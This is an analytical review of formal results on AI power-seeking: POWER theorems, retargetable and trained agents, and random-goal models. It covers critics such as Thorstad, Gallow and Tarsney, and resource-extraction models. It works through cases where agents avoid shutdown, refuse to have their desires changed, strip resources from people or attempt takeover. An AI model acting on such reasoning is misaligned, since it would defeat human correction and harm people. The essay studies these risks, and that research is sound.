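Staying alive is the better choice in four of the six arrangements, and the same would be true for any three different numbers. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that at least as many arrangements favour the first action as the second, whichever set of rewards one starts with. When the first action gives the agent strictly more worthwhile options, more arrangements favour it for at least some sets. This definition doesn't require anyone to say which goals are likely, but the result is a count and not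 a probability, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others in practice.

They have two main results:

- **Keeping options open.** Suppose that everything the agent could do after action B has a counterpart among the things it could do after action A, and that it has no other way of getting to either set of states. Then most reward functions make A at least as good a choice as B. If the agent also can't come back from B, then A leads to at least as much POWER under most of them. This holds for any discount rate.
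- **Where patient agents end up.** An agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future tends to end up in the part of the world that offers more places to stay, or more loops to go round. In particular, it tends not to stay for ever in any one given state if others are available.

The proof pairs each reward function that favours B with one that favours A, by swapping the rewards of B's states with those of their counterparts under A. No two reward functions get the same partner, so at least as many favour A as favour B.

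The result about options requires a very close match between the two regions, which few realistic environments have. The result about patient agents doesn't depend on what happens on the way to where the agent ends up, so it covers many more environments, but it is proved only for the limiting case of perfect patience. It also bears most directly on shutdown, which it treats much like any other spot where a robot might stand still. A patient robot also tends not to stay for ever in the exact centre of a room, but it can cross the centre on its way somewhere else. It can't pass through shutdown like that, so to end up anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

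The theorems are not true by definition, even though optimal agents do well and POWER measures how well an agent can do. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the optimal action usually leads to the position with less POWER. One action leads to a position from which the agent can reach three end states, with a POWER of 3/4. Another leads to a position from which it can reach only two of those three, with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of the draws, because it leads to those two end states more directly, and the detour through the more powerful position is worthwhile only when the third is the best.

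Both results are about one agent and its options. The theorems treat any people in the model as part of the environment, like the ghosts, and don't measure what those people are able to do. The claim that agents will gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents" therefore remains a conjecture. Proving it would require a measure of the other agents' power too, which some later models of two agents provide. The theorems mostly support the usefulness step. They assume the pursuit step, since an optimal policy does whatever is most useful, and they don't address rivalry or conflict.

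### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems rarely find the best policy in a complicated world, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument doesn't require it. The argument requires only that changing the agent's settings, such as its rewards, could redirect it. They call a way of making decisions retargetable from A to B if, whenever the settings make the agent choose A, some swap of the settings makes it choose B. If *n* different swaps all work and never produce the same settings twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. For Pac-Man, one can swap the reward for death with the reward for either the cherry or the apple, so *n* is 2, which matches the four-to-two vote.

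Many procedures pass this test, including some that don't seem to pursue a goal. One example is a Pac-Man who picks one of the three endings at random. He survives two times out of three, which counts as a tendency to seek power in the formal sense, even though he has no goal. A Pac-Man who always goes left fails the test, because changing the rewards doesn't change what he does.

In their longer example, an agent plays Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items across many rooms. The question is whether it will leave the first room. If the agent picks the most rewarding screen it could be looking at after 1,000 steps, it leaves under nearly every reward function, because there are far more possible screens outside the room than inside. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores so badly that it never gets out under any reward function,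 so it isn't retargetable in this way. An algorithm that can find three more rooms might stay for the key when keys are worth more than swords, but would go out for the sword if someone swapped the two values.

This result leads Turner and Tadepalli to speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. On this view, the agents of 2022 were harmless because they weren't capable enough to resist shutdown, not because their goals favoured allowing it. Their speculation is plausible, because people want methods that can train a system for many different tasks. But a method that can produce a shutdown-resisting agent under some rewards might not do so under the rewards developers choose.

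The strength of the result in this game also depends heavily on what one shuffles. If one shuffles the rewards of whole screens, the overwhelming majority of the resulting goals favour leaving the first room. But it is more natural to describe a goal by the values of the four kinds of item, and if one shuffles only those, the general theorem guarantees only that at least as many goals favour leaving as staying in the four-room case.

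The choice can even reverse the prediction. Suppose the player will die at the start unless it climbs down a ladder, and it has four other actions. If we shuffle the rewards for final outcomes, most settings favour climbing down and staying alive. If we shuffle the rewards for the actions themselves, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other actions as favour the ladder, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli regard an agent with rewards for actions as less worrying but also less useful, because people mostly want AI systems that they can direct towards outcomes. That is a sensible reason to count outcomes, but it depends on what people want from AI rather than on the mathematics.

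### Agents that have been trained

A trained system's goal isn't chosen at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to include training in the model. They consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, and call these the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for example, designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour was compatible with either the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

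Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Its behaviour in training doesn't constrain the rewards of states it never visited, so swapping those rewards around produces a new goal that fits its training behaviour equally well.

Suppose an agent gets a one-time reward of 8 for shutting down, or 0.5 per step for sitting on a charging dock. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the dock is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, the dock is worth 80 and shutdown is worth 0.5, so the agent avoids shutdown. Every state that the agent can keep returning to allows another swap like this, provided the agent is patient enough. With *n* such states, and leaving ties aside, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least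 90% when *n* = 9.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random pick from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient.
- From the new situation, it can't get back to any state it saw in training.

The ban on negative rewards rules out cases like the idealised agents that seek death. But the random pick and the complete break with training matter more, because together they mean that the agent has learned nothing from training about what is good or bad in the new situation.

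CoinRun is their own example of such a break, and even there the agent didn't choose a destination at random. It kept doing what had worked before, so someone who knew what the training levels looked like could have guessed which wrong goal it would have. The result is therefore informative where training leaves an agent's preferences open, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Is resisting shutdown the right premise?

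Thorstad raises three objections to the original theorems and thinks they also apply to many of the later ones. He calls the first premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that AI systems are likely to have goals whose pursuit would disempower humanity. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown. They would help answer someone who says that people could just turn a dangerous system off, but they don't show that the system would be dangerous in the first place.

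A defender might reply that an agent that wants to keep its options open would take as many resources as it could and stop people from interfering. Thorstad answers that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

The row of doors illustrates how strong the incentive would be. Suppose an agent can reach 100 end states peacefully and another 900 only by taking over. In 90% of draws, its best end state is among the 900, so an agent that cares about nothing else would take over. But it would gain only about 0.009 per step on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it also lost 0.05 per step by taking over, because it gives some weight to people's interests, it would leave them alone in more than 99% of draws. Taking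 over can therefore be optimal for most goals even when the incentive is so weak that almost any scruple would cancel it.

This calculation depends on rewards having an upper limit. If a few of the 900 end states could be worth a thousand times as much as anything the agent can get peacefully, a small scruple would not be enough to keep the agent peaceful. This might be true of an agent that wants endless digits of pi. Whether real goals are like this is an open question, and it can't be settled by relabeling, which only rearranges the rewards already assumed.

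Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that agents will have catastrophic goals. But shutdown avoidance can matter even when a system's goal is only mildly faulty. A company would ordinarily switch such a system off and fix it, but if the system resists, a small problem becomes a lasting one. The theorems are therefore relevant to how well people could correct mistakes.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment in which a large network of states, called Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state. Once inside, the agent can move freely between states but can never leave, and it does only something harmless there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem about options implies that most reward functions favour going in. With two permanent rooms outside and 98 states in Dreamland, the best state is in Dreamland for 98% of independent reward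 draws.

He thinks this leaves defenders with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which gives developers an easy fix. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would not be tempted by 98 versions of it. But if Dreamland's many states don't make it more attractive than shutdown, then the fact that shutdown is a single state can't be why agents avoid it.

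The second answer is surely right, and it seriously weakens the counting argument, because the share of goals that favour keeping options open depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. Montezuma's Revenge had the same problem, since counting screens gave a different total from counting items.

The objection is weaker against the conclusion that agents would avoid shutdown. Russell's coffee robot would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, because there is no coffee in either. So would any agent whose goal is about the outside world, which is the kind of agent companies want to build. But this is the informal argument from the coffee story again, which relies on what the goals are about and gets no extra support from counting possible goals.

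### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn very little about what an agent will do from relabelings of its values, because it acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. The theorems would still be worrying if an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged versions, but Thorstad argues that this is often false. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person.

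If he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, there are 24 ways to assign his four values to those options, and a crime gets the highest value in 18 of them. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of committing a crime, or that adding a fourth crime to the list would raise that chance to 80%.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, so they show at most that those people should use some judgement. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney's concern is that results which need strong assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support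 to a claim about a wide range of goals.

This seems the strongest of the three objections, because it applies even with a perfect way of dividing the world into states. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem deals with trained agents but doesn't answer the objection, because it assumes that training picks at random from the compatible goals, which is the point in dispute.

However, the objection doesn't show that trained systems are less likely to avoid shutdown than the count suggests. An agent that prefers being off to anything else does no work, so developers will tend to discard it unless they have deliberately built it that way, as Conitzer proposes. This selection could make systems that accept shutdown rarer than they would be if goals were assigned at random. It could also make murderous goals far rarer, because developers discard those too. The count is a poor guide in both cases, since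 it could underestimate how many trained systems avoid shutdown and overestimate how many have murderous goals.

### Turner's reservations about reward

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from the theorems. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, though he said the thesis did not lay out the full case for this.

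He had already suggested that the theorems were a reason to build AI differently. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called maximising an objective an unnatural way to get the properties people want from a powerful AI system. A maximising agent picks whichever achievable outcome scores highest, and the theorems show that, for most goals, this tends to favour keeping options open.

Turner later doubted a more basic assumption of the theorems, which vary the reward function and treat it as the agent's goal. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that this is usually the wrong way to think about a trained system. If an agent rewarded for eating pizza wanted reward as such, it would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Turner saw no good reason to expect this of most trained agents. During training, reward strengthens whatever patterns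 in the network led to it, so the agent may care about pizza, or about something that went along with pizza, without caring about reward at all. A note he added in 2023 restricts the essay to a common family of training methods that make rewarded actions more likely without using a model of the world to plan ahead.

Turner and Tadepalli give the same caveat in a footnote, where they say they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that these functions describe a trained agent's goals. The problem is worst for the original theorems, which show that most reward functions favour staying on. If a reward function isn't a goal, it doesn't follow that most goals of trained agents favour staying on.

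The result about retargetable agents holds up better because it assumes only that training with different rewards would produce agents that pursue different things, not that those agents want reward. Turner and Tadepalli thought this assumption was likely true but called it speculation. To apply the result, someone would still have to find out which rewards produce which behaviour, which takes experiments for a large neural network.

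Turner's doubt does not make AI systems look any safer. If a reward function doesn't determine a system's goals, even developers who carefully choose a reward function that favours accepting shutdown can't be sure that the trained system will accept shutdown.

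## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

The philosophers Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Tarsney avoid Turner's problem with reward by leaving out rewards and training. Both start with an agent whose goals are unknown and ask how much of its behaviour we could predict just from knowing that it is rational. By rational they mean that it maximises expected utility: it gives each outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, weights those numbers by how likely each outcome is, and picks the option with the highest total.

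Both draw the agent's goals at random, but they reach quite different results, mostly because of one assumption about what the agent can care about.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, which might want to calculate digits of pi or to put the Nike logo on the moon. He represents its desires as a list of numbers, one for each way the world could go, and draws the numbers at random under three conditions:

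- No world has a higher number than any other on average.
- A number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it.
- How much Sia likes some worlds is no guide to how much it likes the others.

For the sake of argument, Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligence must have desires and that training it for a task would leave those desires random, though he thinks one could reasonably doubt either claim.

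Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. For example, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the delivery.

His first main result is that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, if Sia can keep its money or give it away, and has no later choices to make, the odds are 50/50. This is because flipping the strength of every desire to the other side of the average turns any set of desires that favours keeping the money into an equally likely set that favours giving it away.

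### The biases he finds

Sia's choices become somewhat predictable when it has more than two options, or when one choice leads to others. Gallow calls Sia biased towards an act if it chooses that act more often than it would by picking at random.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, another has two equally likely outcomes, and a third has four, with no outcome shared between them. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, it chooses these acts about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, the same odds as in Gallow's illustration. The average value of four outcomes tends to be middling, while a single outcome can be very good or very bad, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. The effect is limited because even an act whose value is always close to the average is the best choice whenever both others fall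 below average, which happens a quarter of the time.

Sia is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If the prizes' values all follow the same distribution, today's prize is as likely as not to beat any particular one of tomorrow's, but it has only a 10% chance of being the best of the ten. Sia therefore waits 90% of the time.

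The last bias is towards keeping its desires, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow recovers. Suppose an engineer offers to reprogram the coffee robot to prefer tea. If it refuses, it can still choose between coffee and tea, but if it accepts, it will fetch tea. Refusing therefore gives access to two of the three possible results. If the robot's desire for each result is drawn independently from the same distribution, it refuses two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their desires, but its objection is weakest when, as here, the agent knows about the change in advance.

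Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He suspects that self-improvement leaves more to chance, because an agent can't foresee what it would choose once it was more intelligent.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue against survival as a convergent goal. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game can last five rounds, there are six possible plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. A Sia that is equally likely to adopt any plan and then sticks to it would play the first round five times out of six, because playing leads to more choices.

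This example depends on Sia having separate desires about how many rounds it plays. If Sia cares only whether it ends up alive, it takes the safe option when it prefers living and plays when it prefers dying, so the bias towards playing disappears. Few of the goals anyone would give an AI system would make it care about rounds of roulette for their own sake.

### Whole plans and first steps

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, a reader objected that his models left out the actions people worry about, such as building technology and then using it to change the world more. Gallow replied that his result also covers whole plans. If Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

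The reader answered that this doesn't settle how Sia will begin. Suppose nine of ten plans start by building a tool. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia starts by building the tool 90% of the time, even if any two plans are evenly matched. The reader is right, and the example of the ten prizes works the same way. Gallow accepted that plans that gain power early may be more numerous, but thought they might also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

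Another reader objected to the assumption that Sia's liking for one world is no guide to its liking for others. Someone who would enjoy a world with 1,000 cups of coffee would probably enjoy one with 1,001. Without this connection between similar worlds, ten nearly identical options are worth as much to Sia as ten very different ones. Thorstad's Dreamland exposed the same fault in the counting theorems. The assumption also leaves out much of the value of technology, which lets an agent reach worlds very different from the present one.

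### Why a bias isn't a forecast

Gallow argues against Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. He argues that even a real bias gives this claim little support, because an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but both answers are unlikely.

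It is also unclear whether the biases would make Sia more or less likely to get rid of people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the success of a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. People might limit Sia's choices, but living among other agents also gives it more decisions to make. People might try to change Sia's desires or help satisfy them.

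These replies show that the biases don't establish Bostrom's conclusion, but not that an attack on humanity is unlikely, because Gallow mostly says of each bias that more argument is needed. How reassuring this is depends on what one feared. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Tarsney's orderings of power

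Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and tries to state it without the theorems' assumptions about rewards and environments. His random agent also maximises expected utility. He assumes that its goals are as likely to favour one outcome as another, that it could have any pattern of preferences, and that it prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that how much it values one outcome is independent of how much it values another.

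The agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. At each point it has a range of lotteries available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when this range is wider. A ranking of options by power is convergent in one of three grades:

- *weakly*, if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower;
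- *strictly*, if it is more likely to choose the higher;
- *absolutely*, if it chooses the higher with probability 1.

The grade has to hold for every way of drawing the goals that meets Tarsney's conditions. He tries several definitions of "wider".

**Inclusion**, where one set of options contains another, is the simplest case. Suppose one café serves coffee and tea, and another serves coffee, tea and juice. An agent that likes juice best goes to the second, and any other agent has no preference between them. If each drink is equally likely to be the agent's favourite and it settles ties with a coin, it picks the second café two thirds of the time. That makes inclusion strictly but not absolutely convergent.

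**Interiority** requires the range to grow in every direction. Suppose a clumsy robot can aim for coffee, tea or juice, and serves the drink it aims for half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A repair would raise the chance of serving the intended drink to 80% and lower the chance of each of the others to 10%. If the robot values coffee at 1, tea at 0.4 and juice at 0, aiming for coffee has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6 before the repair and 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.84 after it. Every agent with any preference among the drinks would choose a free repair, so interiority is absolutely convergent.

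**Permuted inclusion** ignores which particular outcomes are on offer. A kiosk with coffee and tea offers more than one with only juice, even though neither menu contains the other, because relabelling juice as coffee would make the second menu part of the first. This covers many more choices, but it is only weakly convergent. Tarsney's counterexample, put in terms of drinks, offers these lotteries:

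| Option | Coffee | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

A random agent is equally likely to go up or down, because agents that prefer coffee to tea go up and agents that prefer tea go down. Going down offers the same lottery as going up, but with coffee and tea swapped, plus an extra option. That option attracts only agents that would have gone down anyway.

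Tarsney also combines the last two versions into **permuted interiority**, in which the smaller range must fit strictly inside the larger one after relabelling. This version is strictly but not absolutely convergent, because an agent may still want things that only the less powerful option offers.

### Survival, information and money

Survival satisfies inclusion if we idealise a little. A destroyed agent leaves behind a single lottery over what happens next. If it survives, it can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. The idealisation fails for an agent that wants to be dead, because doing nothing leaves it alive.

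Free information also shouldn't leave an agent worse off, whatever its goals, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't learned it. Tarsney connects this to a 1966 theorem by I. J. Good, which shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

Like the repair, money, energy and computing power can make the agent more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. Tarsney admits that the connection is weaker for resources, since few of them help with every goal.

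### Is "power is useful" true by definition?

If power means the ability to get what you want at no cost, it is obviously useful. Gallow points out that cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, though their usefulness doesn't make anyone fear AI. Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition".

Tarsney's definitions avoid the simplest version of this charge because they don't mention what the agent wants. One can check that the café with juice offers more without knowing whether the customer likes juice. He grants that his first two results are elementary, but thinks they are still informative. They cover survival and information with one general claim, and they imply that an agent may give something up to gain power. An agent offered the repair, for example, would accept a small enough risk of an outcome it disliked in order to get it.

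That seems a fair answer, but it depends on very demanding definitions. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so Tarsney expects few options to satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly. He compares such options to free information and infinitely repeated games, which don't exist either but are useful approximations. Whether a given resource comes close enough is an empirical question. Gallow mentions that having more options can also make an agent worse off, for example through the effort of choosing or the resentment of others who have fewer.

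### Does it matter how the coffee arrives?

In Tarsney's examples, coffee is the same outcome whichever café it comes from. Gallow mostly assumes that the agent's choice is part of the outcome, so coffee from one café and coffee from the other are different worlds, and how much Sia likes one doesn't indicate how much it likes the other. On that assumption, no option includes another, so Tarsney's simplest ordering does not rank any of them.

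Gallow treats the same result reached by different means as two unrelated outcomes because an agent may care about the means. If Sia wants to calculate pi, for example, it may not want to take time off to turn people into computers, and a model shouldn't exclude that possibility. But a model can account for the lost time by subtracting the digits Sia would have calculated, while still treating a million digits as the same result however Sia gets them. Similarly, an agent that wants coffee mostly wants it whichever café it comes from.

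The share of robots that accept the repair depends on which assumption we use. Under Tarsney's, every robot with a preference accepts. Under Gallow's, if desires also follow a bell curve, roughly two thirds do. Most accept because the first bias Gallow identifies is towards choices that leave less to chance, as the repair does. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance, and he may be right. But when a resource works by making an agent's plans more reliable, the same bias makes the agent more likely to acquire it in his model.

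Real agents probably care mainly about results but also to some extent about how they get them, as Thorstad does when he declines to rob a bank. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could stop an agent from taking it, so no goal would be absolutely convergent for such agents. But if nothing is known about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, and he suspects the agent would still be more likely to choose power than not. This may not hold for a trained system, because its developers may have made an aversion much more likely.

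### Options that power can't rank

None of Tarsney's orderings ranks every pair of options, and he proves that no complete ranking could be even weakly convergent. Suppose the robot can install one of two devices. The first lets it rule out one drink and get either of the others with equal probability. The second lets it raise the chance of one drink to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Value with the first device | Value with the second device |
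|---|---|---|
| Anything but tea (coffee 1, juice 1, tea 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only coffee (coffee 1, tea 0, juice 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Agents that are easy to please want to avoid the worst outcome, so they choose the first device, while agents that are hard to please choose the second. Tarsney's conditions allow a population where nearly every agent is easy to please or one where nearly every agent is hard to please. Without knowing which population an agent comes from, nobody can say which device it will probably choose, so neither device counts as giving more power in a way that predicts behaviour.

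A single number such as POWER is therefore of limited use, because a different view of which goals are likely can reverse its ranking. The same problem arises in many ordinary decisions about power. A stronger army and a richer economy would give a government different abilities, and its choice between them depends on what it wants to do.

### Close to absolute power

The prediction is firmer when the agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected utility could do no better than to have absolute power, and most such agents would do worse without it. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as well off. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most such agents,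 unless seeking it meant giving up too much or they could already expect a very good outcome without it.

Those exceptions could be large. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and an attempt at near-absolute power gives it about 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that expects 0.2 from leaving things as they are will try if its chance of success is above 20%, while one that expects 0.9 will try only if its chance is above 90%. So the prediction that an agent will seek power is strongest when the agent is very capable but has poor prospects under existing arrangements. People may be able to influence both its capabilities and its prospects.

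Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict much less about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything near absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet private life.

### Where they agree

Gallow and Tarsney both conclude that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but neither thinks this alone makes catastrophe the likely result of building a superintelligence. Neither argues that real AI systems will have random goals. Gallow assumes random goals to see what would follow, and Tarsney leaves open whether future systems will have values that make them disinclined to seek power, or that make any power they gain harmless. He also notes that one agent can gain power, in his sense, without leaving less for others.

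Tarsney, Gallow and Thorstad also agree that predictions would improve with more information about an agent's goals or how it acquired them. Tarsney's negative result shows that predicting a choice can require knowing how the agent acquired its goals. Gallow calls for careful empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if any. Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad argues that we can't show that an agent will seek power in a harmful way by assuming almost nothing about its motives.

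## Models of when one agent's power costs another

Whether one agent's gain is another's loss depends on what it acquires, how much of it there is and who else needs it. If a farmer widens her irrigation ditch, for example, her downstream neighbour loses nothing until the river runs low.

### Ten units of energy

Two AI systems share a building that supplies ten units of energy a day. One is looking for a proof in number theory and the other is modelling ocean currents, and neither cares about the other's work.

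Suppose each system's chance of success equals its share of the energy. With five units each, both have a 50% chance. If the prover takes a sixth unit from the other system, its chance rises to 60% and the other's falls to 40%. The energy is completely rivalrous, even though the two goals are unrelated.

Now suppose the proof takes three units and the ocean model four, and neither system has any use for more. Both succeed, with three units left over. They would compete again if they needed six and seven units, or if the prover, like Bostrom's paperclip counter, could never be completely sure that it had done enough.

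The building might also have ten units of computer memory, with each system starting with five units of both resources. Suppose the prover's chance of success depends only on its share of the memory, and the ocean modeller's only on its share of the energy. If the prover trades all its energy for the modeller's memory, each system has all ten units of the resource it needs, and its chance of success rises from 50% to 100%.

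The goals are the same throughout, so we can't tell whether two agents are rivals just from knowing that their goals are unrelated. Instrumental convergence implies that agents with different goals will often want the same resources, which makes such convenient swaps less likely. But there may be enough of a resource, such as energy, for all the agents that want it.

### One pizza, several orders

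Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't scarce at all. Some friends are ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any combination of toppings by asking for it.

The friends have power because they defer to one another. Their shared tastes only mean that nobody has a reason to use it. If two of them insisted on different toppings at the same moment, they couldn't both get their way, so each friend has absolute power only as long as the others don't use theirs.

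Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can secure the outcome it wants only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power will then also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. He leaves to future work the formal question of when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal.

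His reasoning seems right for outcomes that people have to share, but friends who order separate dishes can want different things without anyone having to defer. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), which studies rules for turning people's preferences into outcomes, calls an agent "non-autarkic" if she can't change her own outcome without changing someone else's, as when friends share one pizza. The change doesn't always make the other person's outcome worse, since a friend who adds olives may please the whole table, so being non-autarkic makes rivalry possible but not certain.

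### An agent that strips what it doesn't care about

An agent can also become a rival without caring how other people's affairs turn out, if it wants something they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled such an agent in a world made up of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one, which may use up resources or produce more. Resources include energy, matter, technology and the means of space travel. The agent adds up how much it likes the final state of every region and picks the plan with the highest total.

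A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Solar panels are the motivating example, since they take energy to make but later repay it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things:

- If the agent doesn't care about a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan extracts something from the region.
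- If those extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts something.
- This remains true if the agent does care about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

Suppose the agent can score 100 in the rest of the world without a valley's resources and 130 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the valley is worth 20 to the agent, every optimal plan takes something from the valley. If the difference is worth 40, the theorem does not apply. The agent might leave the valley alone, or it might take timber without doing much damage.

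A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates the theorems. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into a permanent X and releases one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give more weight to some regions than others.

Suppose people live in a region of four cells and like the pattern 0101. If the agent gives that region no weight and there are at least four 0s elsewhere, it burns all four of the people's cells, or all but one, and uses the energy to make 1s outside the region. If it gives the region a lot of weight, it turns as many of the cells as it can into 1s. The people lose their pattern under every optimal plan, because the pattern needs two 0s and at most one survives in the region.

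The model was partly a reply to writers who expected powerful machines to be harmless for economic reasons. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that such machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that having more energy elsewhere would not be enough to make an agent spare the Earth's, because it could take both. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about ten times that amount. To show that the agent would leave this energy alone, one has to show that collecting it takes more resources than it yields.

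J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser argued that intelligent machines would behave well because trade and cooperation are useful to almost everyone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than force would. They think the usefulness of trade protects people only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### Would it strip the Earth?

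The answer to Tipler works only if the agent can build enough machines to collect energy in both places. Suppose a machine takes 5 units of energy to build, and collects 50 in the asteroid belt or 8 on Earth. An agent that can build unlimited machines will put them in both places, because even those on Earth yield a net gain of 3 units each. If it can build only a hundred, and the belt has room for all of them, it will put none on Earth. The theorems allow for this by requiring that the cheap lunch use only idle resources, but an agent that keeps growing might not stay short of machines for long.

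*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) objects that work on power-seeking usually takes the environment as given, leaving out the agent's choice of where to operate. If a model includes only the Earth, seeking power will look like seeking control of the Earth. This objection is reasonable for many models but weaker against Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, because their agent can expand into other regions. That agent still comes back for the Earth's resources if they are worth the trip.

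Thorstad finds the first two theorems unsurprising. He grinds coffee beans every morning because he has no concern for them, and we should expect an agent with no concern for people to treat them no better. The third theorem does cover agents that care about people, but it shows only that they will make some trade-offs, as any sensible planner does, not that those trade-offs will be catastrophic.

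The theorems may show even less than this. "Extracting something" covers any action that brings in new resources, including buying timber at a fair price. The agent in the valley could satisfy the third theorem by opening a shop. Whether it robs people instead depends on what it would lose by doing so, which the theorems don't specify.

Thorstad also points out that designers choose how much weight the agent gives to the human region. If they make it large, the agent should move resources into the region rather than out of it. This is a good answer to indifference, but the people who like 0101 would still have a problem, because an agent that gives their region a large weight would fill it with 1s. A large weight helps only if the agent also values roughly what the people there value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume the agent won't, because human preferences are complicated and independent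 of the agent's, but Thorstad is right that they assert this rather than prove it.

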